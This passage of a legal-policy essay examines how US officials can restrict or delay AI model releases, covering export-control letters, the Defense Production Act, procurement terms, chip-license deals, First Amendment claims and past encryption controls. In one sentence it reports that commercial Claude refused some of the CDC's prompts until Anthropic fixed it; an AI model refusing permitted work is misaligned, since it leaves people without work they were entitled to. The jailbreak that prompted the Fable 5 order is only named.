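Hegseth's other threat in February, to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, would have worked in the opposite direction. The act lets the president require a company to accept a defense order and fill it before its other orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. A company that willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual can go to prison for up to a year.

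It is unclear whether Hegseth could have used the act to obtain Claude without restrictions. Commerce's rules generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold the military an unrestricted Claude. The government could have replied, fairly persuasively, that the software was identical and only the contract differed. It would have been harder to make Anthropic train a new model that behaved differently.

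Hegseth never carried out the threat. Lin treated the threat as evidence against him, because using the act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, but a few days later Hegseth called the company a danger to it.

The Defense Production Act is a poor tool for stopping a release. A factory that has to send its first thousand masks to the army can sell the next thousand to anyone, and a software company can supply the army without making other customers wait, unless it runs short of computing power. Copies of a model are not scarce, and the president can use the act to control general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that a material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the military can't otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting the market.

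When data-center capacity is scarce, officials could try to delay a launch by using the Defense Production Act to claim a developer's servers for government work. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried. President Biden used a different part of the act in a 2023 executive order that made developers report on their largest training runs and safety tests. Those reports gave officials information but no power to block a model, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

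### Purchasing terms

The government can usually decide what to buy, and it doesn't need a national security finding to do so. Hegseth used this power on January 9, 2026, when he instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause governs what the customer may do with a model, so a developer can accept it without changing the model.

Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" directs federal agencies to buy only language models whose behavior meets two standards, which it calls truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A developer that fails them can lose federal sales but may still release the same model to everyone else. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand similar changes to a model's behavior as a condition of release. It bases this concern on the administration's past conduct and does not claim that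 such a demand has been made.

Developers can also keep the two markets apart by making a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A smaller developer might find it cheaper to build one model that satisfies the government and sell it to everyone. Federal purchasing terms would then shape the public model too, even though nobody had forbidden a different one.

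### Bargains over chip licenses

Officials can also demand something in return for a license. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. The administration said in July that it would allow the sales, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated the figure down.

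The bargain is hard to reconcile with the purpose of export controls. Nvidia's payment does not make a chip that would help the Chinese military any less dangerous, and there was little reason to require a license for a chip that would not help it. Supporters could say that the security case was close and that the public should share in the profits from a risk it was taking, but that is an argument about fairness, and the payment does not reduce the risk.

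There were also two legal objections. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on exports, and the Supreme Court applied that ban strictly in the 1990s. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exporters because the government based it on the value of the cargo, not on the services the exporter used. A fee set as a percentage of sales has the same defect. The ECRA also bars Commerce from charging a fee in connection with a license application.

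The government can argue that the companies agreed to pay, so the money was neither a tax nor a fee. But Nvidia could not lawfully sell the chips without a license, so its agreement is weak evidence that it chose freely. Nvidia was also the obvious company to bring a lawsuit, but it had little reason to challenge a deal that reopened a large market. Such deals are useful to officials partly because they give the company most likely to have a good case a reason not to sue.

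Later that August, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation putting the 15 percent into effect. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China and the government would take 25 percent. A month later he imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Chips made in Taiwan could pass through the United States on their way to China, so the government could collect its share as an import duty, which the ban on export taxes does not cover.

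In exchange for easing restrictions on a model, officials can seek a promise about the developer's conduct instead of money. When Lutnick eased the June restrictions, he cited Anthropic's promise to cooperate on standards and releases. Such a promise avoids the export-tax problem, and officials may value it more than a share of revenue. However, officials can't offer to lift a license requirement unless one exists, so this kind of pressure depends on the disputed claim that hosted access is an export.

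### Cloud providers, investors and pending approvals

A developer that doesn't own enough data centers depends on the companies that do. The clearest documented attempt to exploit that dependence was Hegseth's February ban on commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon sells cloud services to the military and, as Rozenshtein notes, also supplies Anthropic with computing power. Taken literally, Hegseth's words would have required Amazon to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. If the big cloud companies had all chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic might have lost the servers that run its models, which would have taken Claude offline without an export letter.

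The government later conceded that no statute authorized this ban. But Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have enforced it anyway by quietly giving future contracts to companies that complied. A contractor that lost a bid would have had trouble proving why.

In June, Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, warned the government about Fable 5. There is no public evidence that officials then asked Amazon to limit Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic's investors raised concerns about the Pentagon label, according to Lin's ruling, but this doesn't show that officials had contacted them.

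The evidence that officials use pending approvals as pressure is weaker still. A company that wants to sell shares to the public needs the Securities and Exchange Commission to clear its registration, and a delay at the wrong moment could be costly. Semafor mentioned that OpenAI was considering postponing its share sale, "perhaps coincidentally", around the time officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6. The reported reasons were market conditions and SpaceX's volatile debut, so any link to the request is speculation.

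The Center for American Progress more plausibly infers that OpenAI must have noticed the government's action against Anthropic, since OpenAI signed its own contract for classified Pentagon work the next day. OpenAI surely had noticed, but it also had an ordinary commercial reason to want the contract.

### How the powers compare

Only the export letter has taken a model off the market. The supply-chain label was almost as fast, but Hegseth announced it publicly and Anthropic won its first injunction 17 days after suing. Bargains and quiet pressure on business partners are harder to challenge, because the company may have agreed to the bargain or may be unable to prove the pressure.

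| Means | Legal basis | Speed | Publicity | Ease of challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export-control letter | ECRA and EAR; disputed for hosted models | Hours | Private unless someone discloses it | Hard to stop before the harm is done |
| Supply-chain-risk label | § 3252 and § 4713 | Days | Public in Anthropic's case | Clear route to court, but the results are split |
| Defense Production Act | Strong for ordinary supplies; doubtful for unrestricted models or blocking a release | Potentially days | Orders can be private | Possible in court; no direct precedent for AI models |
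| Purchasing terms | Broad power to choose what to buy | Weeks or months | Usually public | Easy to decline, harder to overturn |
| License bargain | Weak if it involves payment | Depends on negotiations | Terms may be private | Hard, because the company has usually agreed |
| Pressure through partners or approvals | Often none | Potentially immediate | Usually private | Hard to prove |

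## Can a court stop the pressure?

A company that thinks a federal agency has broken the law can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or badly reasoned. Congress exempted most export control decisions from that review, so anyone fighting an order like the June letter has to bring a narrower claim, and could lose even with the better reading of the law. A company fighting an informal request has a more promising argument under the First Amendment, but only if releasing a model counts as speech, which is unsettled.

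### What Congress took away

Congress exempted "functions exercised" under the ECRA from the APA's rules on public comment and hearings and from its chapter on judicial review, with two exceptions for penalties (50 U.S.C. § 4821). So the APA did not require Commerce to give Anthropic notice of the June order, and a judge could not use the APA to review whether Commerce had weighed the evidence and explained its decision.

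The National Academies noted that the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export control statute with an exemption from APA review. When that act lapsed, presidents kept the rules in force under IEEPA, the emergency powers statute, which has no such exemption. The D.C. Circuit observed in *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (2010) that the APA authorizes review of final agency action and that Commerce had not claimed any exception. Congress restored the exemption in 2018. If Commerce had based the June order on IEEPA, the order would probably have faced closer review.

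Anthropic could also have appealed to BIS. Under BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, a company has 45 days to appeal an administrative action to the undersecretary, whose decision is final. The undersecretary, Jeffrey Kessler, would have been reviewing a letter signed by his boss. The order would have stayed in force during the appeal unless he suspended it.

### The "Hail Mary pass"

The main statutory argument still available is an ultra vires claim, a claim that an official exceeded the power Congress granted. FedEx brought one after paying Commerce two penalties, of $370,000 and $500,000, over packages it had carried to restricted buyers or destinations. It argued that Commerce could not hold a courier liable for aiding a violation the courier did not know about. Judge Patricia Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, agreed that § 4821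 does not bar every lawsuit. But she held that "garden-variety errors of law or fact" are not enough to win, and FedEx lost.

In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that the standard is strict nationwide. Texas and a local company had challenged a license to store nuclear waste. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that an ultra vires claim works only when an agency acts entirely outside its powers and "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute. He repeated an old D.C. Circuit line calling such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". Farah (2025) reported in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* that the decision could also make presidential actions harder to challenge.

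The closest precedent for the June letter is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce believed that Changji Esquel, a Chinese spinning mill, used forced labor, so it put the mill on the Entity List, which bars foreign companies from receiving most American exports. Changji pointed out that the ECRA's instructions for the list refer to a policy on weapons, terrorism and similar threats, not human rights. Judge Gregory Katsas ruled for Commerce anyway, relying on a clause that lets the secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute, if no law prohibits it.

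Much of his reasoning would hurt a challenge to the June order:

- He doubted that an agency's violation of its own regulations can ever support an ultra vires claim. The best argument against the order is BIS's 2016 explanation of what counts as a "release", and a court might refuse to consider it.
- He would not review the agency's factual findings. Evidence that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor might therefore be irrelevant.
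- He gave no weight to a pending bill that would have addressed the disputed power expressly. The Remote Access Security Act would probably count for as little.
- He added an extra layer of deference because the statute concerns national security and foreign policy.

A challenger would have a stronger argument from the text of the ECRA. It specifically prohibits using § 4817 against informational materials, although a judge would still have to decide that a model qualifies. The section's requirement that agencies first identify a technology might also count as a specific prohibition. But neither limit applies to § 744.22, the military-intelligence rule, so a challenger could win on both points and still face the order.

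To defeat the whole order, a challenger would have to show that hosted access plainly isn't an export under the ECRA. Commerce could answer that the statute's definition of "export" doesn't rule out hosted access, and that the "any other action" clause lets Commerce cover it. That answer is weak, because a clause for carrying out a statute about exports shouldn't let Commerce treat something else as an export. But a judge who thinks Commerce is wrong could rule against it only if the error is extreme, so Commerce would win if the question is close.

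Secrecy is another obstacle. Moloney (2025) complains that Entity List listings "often lack transparency" and that courts can review them only to a limited extent. If Commerce relied on classified information, its lawyers may show that information to the judge alone, so a challenger may have to respond to evidence it can't see.

### Constitutional claims, and who can bring them

Section 4821 does not mention the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a statute bars constitutional claims only if Congress says so very clearly. In the FedEx case, the trial judge considered the company's due process claim on its merits and rejected it.

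Anthropic could have made a due process claim because Commerce gave it no hearing before cutting off its product. The government may sometimes act first in an emergency and hold a hearing later, so the claim would have depended largely on how urgent the danger was and whether a license application or an appeal to Kessler counted as a real hearing.

A First Amendment claim can succeed even against a sanctions order. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the administration from punishing two human rights advocates for communicating with the International Criminal Court, which President Trump had sanctioned. On September 28, 2026, the court refused to dismiss their suit, according to the ACLU's *Court Denies Trump Administration's Bid to Dismiss Case Challenging ICC Sanctions* (2026).

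A plaintiff also needs standing. It must show that it suffered a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would probably fix it. Many people lost access to Fable 5 in June, but they were not equally well placed to sue:

| Possible plaintiff | Why it might have standing | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Commerce addressed the order to it | It was negotiating with the same officials and needed their goodwill |
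| An American company with staff in Canada | The order covered those employees directly | It would have to move fast, and with less information than Anthropic |
| An American company with only American staff at home | It lost the model because of the order | The government could say that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans |
| A Canadian living in Toronto | The order covered her directly | Foreigners abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights |

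### The Legion LegalTech suit

The company that sued, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, and they could no longer do their jobs, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Legion filed its complaint on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). To show a stake in the dispute, it cited a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. It asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order during the case.

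Section 4821 would have been a direct obstacle to the APA claim, and the ECRA claim had to meet the ultra vires standard. The IEEPA argument about informational materials was more promising because it also counted against § 4817. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the exemption for these materials reflects First Amendment values, so Legion's statutory argument was already close to a free-speech argument.

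To get a preliminary injunction, Legion would have had to show that it was likely to win and would suffer harm that a later ruling couldn't repair. Its argument about harm was strong. It called the damage "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said it could never catch up after a suspension because the field moves so fast. But Katsas held in the Changji case that a plaintiff can't get an injunction, however badly it is hurt, without raising at least a serious legal question on the merits.

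Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, did not join the suit. When The Next Web asked for comment, it pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. Anthropic was negotiating to get its models back, and it succeeded.

Commerce withdrew the order on June 30, a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, and no judge ever ruled on the question it raised. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

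An earlier suit might not have helped. If Anthropic had sued over the export order on June 13 and won an injunction in 17 days, as it did against the Pentagon, the injunction would have come on June 30, the day Commerce gave up. Anthropic would also have had to meet a much harder standard.

### Why a withdrawn order leaves no ruling

Federal courts can decide only live disputes. Once Commerce withdrew the letter, a judge had nothing to suspend or set aside, so the case would normally be moot even if Legion had wanted to continue.

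An agency that withdraws a challenged policy can end the case and undo the lower court's ruling, as the D.C. Circuit's *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007) shows. The State Department had a policy of denying the company's applications to export defense articles. The company sued, a district judge issued an opinion, and the company appealed. Then, in April 2007, the State Department told the company by letter that it was ending the policy and would consider its applications case by case. The court dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the district court's opinion. It left open whether the APA applies to such license denials, the question that mattered to other exporters.

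One exception to this rule applies when a defendant stops what it is doing but could start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and promised not to put him back "based on the currently available information". The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because that promise did not rule out listing him again for the same sort of conduct. Lutnick's withdrawal is similar because he did not disclaim the power to send another letter, and Kessler's testimony in July suggested that BIS might use that power again.

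The government could reasonably reply that Commerce withdrew the order after Anthropic changed its safeguards, not because a small customer had sued a week earlier, and that some courts apply this exception only when the change responds to litigation. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2023), a dispute over files for 3D-printed guns, Judge Robert Pitman refused to apply it for that reason. But the State Department had given up its power over those files through a published rule that agencies had been working on since 2015. Pitman stressed that officials can't easily revoke such rules, whereas Lutnick could quickly send a new letter.

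The government could also argue that a second order would concern a different model and a different flaw. US Ordnance lost partly because it offered no evidence that the State Department would repeat its conduct. Anthropic could offer such evidence. It will keep releasing powerful models, and none will be impossible to jailbreak, so the circumstances that led to the June order are likely to recur.

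Another exception covers disputes "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged action must be too short to litigate fully, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face it again. An 18-day order easily meets the first condition. Anthropic again has a better case than Legion on the second, because Legion would have to show that officials will probably cut off another model it depends on.

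A claim for money can allow a case to continue after an order ends, because the plaintiff has already lost the money. But the federal government is generally immune from damages for an unlawful regulatory order, and courts have rarely accepted that a trade restriction takes a company's property. So Anthropic might have persuaded a judge to let a case continue, but it would have had to keep suing officials who had just given it what it wanted.

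### When a request becomes coercion

If the government makes only an informal request, a court has no order to set aside, so § 4821 matters less. A plaintiff instead has to prove that officials used a threat to suppress speech.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited a distributor to ask what it had done about the lists, and the distributor stopped selling the books. Although the commission had no power to ban anything, the Supreme Court held that it had set up a system of informal censorship, because people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats".

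In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously applied the same idea to a financial regulator. According to the NRA, Maria Vullo, New York's superintendent of financial services, told the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easier on its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider four factors, none decisive alone: the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

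Officials remain free to persuade, criticize and ask. They also face little personal risk if they go too far. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law was not clear enough when she acted.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a few weeks after *Vullo*, makes it hard for anyone except the company under pressure to sue. Two states and several social media users argued that the Biden administration had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had begun doing so before much of the contact with officials, so the users could not trace particular removals to particular officials or show that it would probably happen again. The justices did not decide whether the government had coerced anyone.

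### The ICEBlock cases

The best recent test involving American software concerns apps for tracking immigration agents. ICEBlock let people report where they had seen Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers. According to the developer's *Amended Complaint* (2026), Attorney General Pam Bondi announced on October 2, 2025, that her department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app from their App Store", and that Apple had done so. Calvert writes in *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi* (2026) that a case like this was only a matter of time after the two 2024 rulings.

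The developer, Joshua Aaron, sued Bondi and other officials, but not Apple, in Washington in December 2025. He wants an order barring officials from pressuring app distributors or threatening to prosecute him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for Pushing Apple to Block Anti-ICE App* (2025). He alleges that he gave up plans for an Android version and changed his travel after officials said he was under investigation.

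In its *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the government argues first that Aaron lacks standing to bring the coercion claim. It says he has only assumed that officials caused the removal and has not distinguished the effect of their criticism from Apple's own reasons. Judge Dabney Friedrich had not ruled on the motion by mid-November 2026, eleven months into the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*.

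A parallel case in Chicago moved faster. Reason's *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms To Censor ICE-Tracking* (2026) reports that Apple had also removed Eyes Up, an app that archives videos of immigration enforcement, and Facebook had closed a group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", after the Justice Department contacted the two companies. AppleInsider's *ICE monitoring app takedowns violated the First Amendment* says Apple told the app makers that law enforcement had reported violations of a guideline against defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited content.

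On April 17, 2026, Judge Jorge Alonso found that officials had probably coerced Apple and Meta. Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had demanded the removals and taken credit for them in posts that he called "thinly veiled threats", according to Engadget's *Judge sides with creators of banned ICE trackers*. In November the government settled, agreeing to make the judge's injunction permanent and to stop pressing the companies to remove the app, as The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reported.

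The users in *Murthy* had to work out from many emails who had caused what. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) points out that here the attorney general had made that connection for the plaintiffs and bragged about it on Fox News. A more discreet official would be much harder to sue. Even with this evidence, the plaintiffs waited about six months for an injunction.

### Applying the factors to GPT-5.6

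The request to delay GPT-5.6 is a harder case than the ICE apps.

What is known about the words and tone officials used with OpenAI favors the government. There is no public evidence that they threatened the company, and Altman's later account of the talks was friendly, but the messages themselves are not public. The June 12 call to Anthropic, with its reported 90-minute deadline, sounds much more like an order.

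*Regulatory power.* The two White House offices that made the request can't license anything, but the Rhode Island commission couldn't ban books either. Lutnick, who had just used regulatory power over hosted models, had also discussed the model with Altman. Courts might one day decide that he never had this power, but a company can reasonably fear a power that an official is already using. This factor favors OpenAI fairly strongly.

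OpenAI gave up a planned open launch and complained about it publicly, so it probably felt it had little choice. But the evidence does not show whether it feared a penalty or only a loss of goodwill.

*Mention of consequences.* No account of the talks includes a warning about what would happen if OpenAI refused. A threat can be implicit, and Fable 5 was offline at the time, but a judge would want more evidence than the timing, such as an email that mentioned Anthropic.

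OpenAI could probably get past a motion to dismiss on these facts if it could also show that the officials were suppressing speech. The officials would say they were trying to stop hackers and had no interest in what the model expresses. That is quite different from objecting to an app because it helps people watch the police. OpenAI's customers would be in a worse position, because *Murthy* would require them to show that the company would have launched sooner without the request.

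The two kinds of case also differ in who has a reason to sue. Apple had little desire to fight over ICEBlock, but the app's developer did. When a developer hosts its own model, officials are pressuring the same company whose product they are holding back. If that company prefers to stay on good terms with them, the only other possible plaintiffs are its customers.

### Is a model speech?

Courts first considered whether software is speech in the 1990s, in lawsuits over export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held 2–1 that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so although the opinion is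 still famous, it is not binding anywhere. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could rehear the case, and a judge dismissed the suit in 2003.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". That holding remains good law in the four states the circuit covers. But the judges added that the government may have more room to regulate code because of what the code does when a computer runs it. They sent the case back to be reconsidered under new export rules and never decided whether the old ones were valid.

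In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an injunction against posting it because the order targeted the program's function.

The dispute over the gun files that Judge Pitman dealt with in 2023 began ten years earlier. Defense Distributed had posted files for 3D-printing guns in 2012, and took them down in May 2013 after the State Department told the company it might have exported technical data without permission. The company sued in 2015 and was denied an injunction. The Fifth Circuit upheld that denial in 2016 because any harm to national security would be permanent once the files were online, but it didn't decide whether the files were speech. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow their release. Litigation in Washington State delayed the change, and responsibility for the files eventually moved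 to the Commerce Department. Pitman then dismissed the remaining case, so the federal government never got a final ruling on the speech question.

The best argument for protecting published weights is that researchers share and study them in scientific work, much as Bernstein shared his code. The Supreme Court has also treated the creation and sharing of data as speech, in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about doctors' prescribing records. The best argument against protection is that nobody can read a few hundred billion numbers the way a programmer reads source code, and people mostly download weights to run them. *Junger* protects code as a way for people to communicate, but weights do that only to a limited extent. A court might protect a researcher who publishes weights to explain a finding, while letting the government regulate the same file as a working tool.

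With hosted access, the customer receives no code, so *Bernstein* and *Junger* help very little. The better argument is that the output is mostly text, which is usually speech. The Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans have a right to receive information, even from abroad. A developer's choices about how its model should answer also look a bit like the editorial work that the Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

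The counterargument is that a developer does not know what its model will write, and nobody at Anthropic means to express anything by a particular bug fix the model produces. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output. The argument from users' rights seems more promising, because a listener's interest in an answer does not depend on whether a human meant it.

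Even if a model's output is speech, the government could restrict access for a reason unrelated to ideas. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that forcing a sale or shutdown of TikTok burdened free speech, but upheld the law because of the risk that China would collect Americans' data. The justices deferred to the government's judgment about that risk. The case is a strong precedent for officials, but an important difference is that Congress debated and passed the TikTok law, whereas Lutnick acted by private letter.

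Hosted access has one advantage over the gun files, whose release worried the Fifth Circuit because nobody could reverse it. If a judge suspended an order against a hosted model and later changed his mind, the developer could switch the model off again. Some harm might occur in between, but it would not last forever as a published file does.

### Prior restraint

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, instead of punishing it afterward. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because a censor can block something that a jury would have found harmless, and the public may never learn what it missed. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would damage national security.

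An export license requirement is a prior restraint if it covers speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban, and that the process must ensure a prompt final ruling by a judge. The withdrawn Bernstein opinion faulted the encryption rules on similar grounds, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no meaningful review by a court. The June order had the same faults. It had no end date, BIS would have started from a presumption of denial, and § 4821 exempted it from ordinary judicial review. That exemption, which makes a statutory challenge so difficult, would therefore help a First Amendment challenger.

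The GPT-5.6 arrangement could also be a prior restraint, even without an order. In *Bantam Books*, the Supreme Court treated informal pressure on distributors as a prior restraint. A developer that has to wait for officials to approve each early customer is in a similar position if it agreed to this because of a threat.

Courts sometimes allow prior restraints, at least temporarily. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other people published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the order. A bomb design is more like working attack code than like a political secret, and a judge shown that a model could disable a power grid might well block its release.

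The government would also argue that *Freedman* does not apply because the June order had nothing to do with content. The order covered recipes and poems as well as exploits, but an order that blocks so much harmless text to stop a little dangerous text is hard to call narrow. If Commerce limited the order to attack code, it would have a better case under export law and would burden much less speech. But officials would then be choosing which answers people may read based on their content, and courts usually judge that kind of restriction most strictly.

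## How has Washington controlled software exports before?

Washington had restricted exports of software for decades before the June letter. Four comparable controls covered encryption, hacking tools, software that finds objects in satellite images, and the weights of very large AI models. In each case the government published rules that applied to every exporter, which it did not do with Anthropic.

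### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department regulated most encryption software as a munition, under the same rules as tanks and missiles, so a company needed the department's license to sell it abroad. The NSA, whose job includes reading foreign messages, advised the department on license applications.

Officials cared mostly about the length of the encryption key. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. From 1992 the State Department readily approved certain mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, but not stronger ones. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, cracked a 40-bit Netscape session in about eight days on borrowed computers.

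The control was hard to apply to software, which people could copy for free. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), which gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. He gave it away, other people posted it online, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 customs investigators began examining whether he had exported a munition without a license. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, because the State Department did not control printed books. In 1994 the department had told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could export a textbook containing encryption code but not a floppy disk of the same code.

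President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in November 1996 with Executive Order 13026. He told officials to control encryption software for what it could do, not for any information in it, and not to treat it as "technology". Thirty years later, Commerce's case against Anthropic depended on nearly the opposite idea, that using a model reveals technology.

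The move to Commerce changed little at first. Companies could export products with 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to build in a way for the government to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that 56-bit encryption was no longer secure by building a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 Commerce let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere after a one-time technical review. It also let anyone post encryption source code online after emailing the government a notice, a rule that would have allowed Zimmermann to release PGP.

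In 2015 companies still had to meet registration, review and reporting requirements, which included sending material to a coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA is based, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). BIS has since dropped the registration requirement and most of the notices for published code, but some duties remain. Makers of some products must still ask BIS to classify those products and wait 30 days, others must file yearly reports, and some sales to foreign governments need a license.

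### Why the encryption controls gave way

Lost sales and foreign competition probably mattered most. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so a German bank that couldn't buy strong encryption from an American company could buy it elsewhere. Software companies, banks and online shops all wanted the rules removed, and more than 250 members of the House cosponsored a bill to relax them. The foreign products gave the industry a security argument as well as a commercial one, because officials could no longer say that the control kept strong encryption out of foreign hands.

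The lawsuits mattered less than their fame suggests. Officials had already relaxed the rules for banks and 56-bit products in 1998, before Daniel Bernstein won his appeal in May 1999 and the White House announced the new policy that September. The big companies also mainly wanted to sell finished programs, which Bernstein's case did not cover. The ruling may still explain why Commerce treated published source code so leniently.

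The export control lasted more than eight years after PGP's release in 1991, even though free copying let people evade it. It could last because most people use whatever software comes with their computer. Foreigners who cared could get PGP, but millions of others browsed the web with 40-bit keys, which was presumably useful to the NSA. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weak export keys of the 1990s.

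### Hacking tools

The export control closest to the worry about Fable 5 concerns "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defenses to steal data or take control. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export lists, agreed to control the equipment and software used to create, deliver and communicate with such programs, and the technology for developing them. It did not control the programs themselves. Roughly, a spyware company would need a license to export the console its customers use, but not the program that ends up on a victim's phone.

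In May 2015, BIS proposed to put this into American law. Exporters would have needed a license for every country but Canada, with almost no exemptions. BIS would have denied licenses by default for products with rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. It could also have demanded source code. The proposal covered commercial products that companies use to test their own defenses, as well as unpublished research on flaws and how to exploit them.

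BIS had asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research, and it got almost 300 comments. The Open Technology Institute (2015) filed jointly with other civil society groups and the computer scientist Collin Anderson. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters said that BIS had described the items badly and covered far more than it meant to, that the licensing burden would be heavy, and that the control on technology could cripple security research. For example, a researcher in Boston who found a flaw in a router might have needed a license to show its German manufacturer how an attack on it worked.

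*Pardon the Intrusion* (Davis Wright Tremaine, September 2015) told companies to expect a second draft. Instead the government went back to Wassenaar and renegotiated the entry in 2016 and 2017. The members agreed to narrow the wording on tools to "command and control" and to exclude ordinary software updates. They also excluded technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, which dealt with the Boston researcher's problem.

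BIS published its rule in October 2021 and put it into effect on March 7, 2022, after a delay that Mohawk Global reported in *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022). Under a new exception, companies can send the controlled tools to most countries without a license. The exception excludes embargoed countries, many government buyers, and most private buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Companies also can't use the exception if they have reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without the owner's permission.

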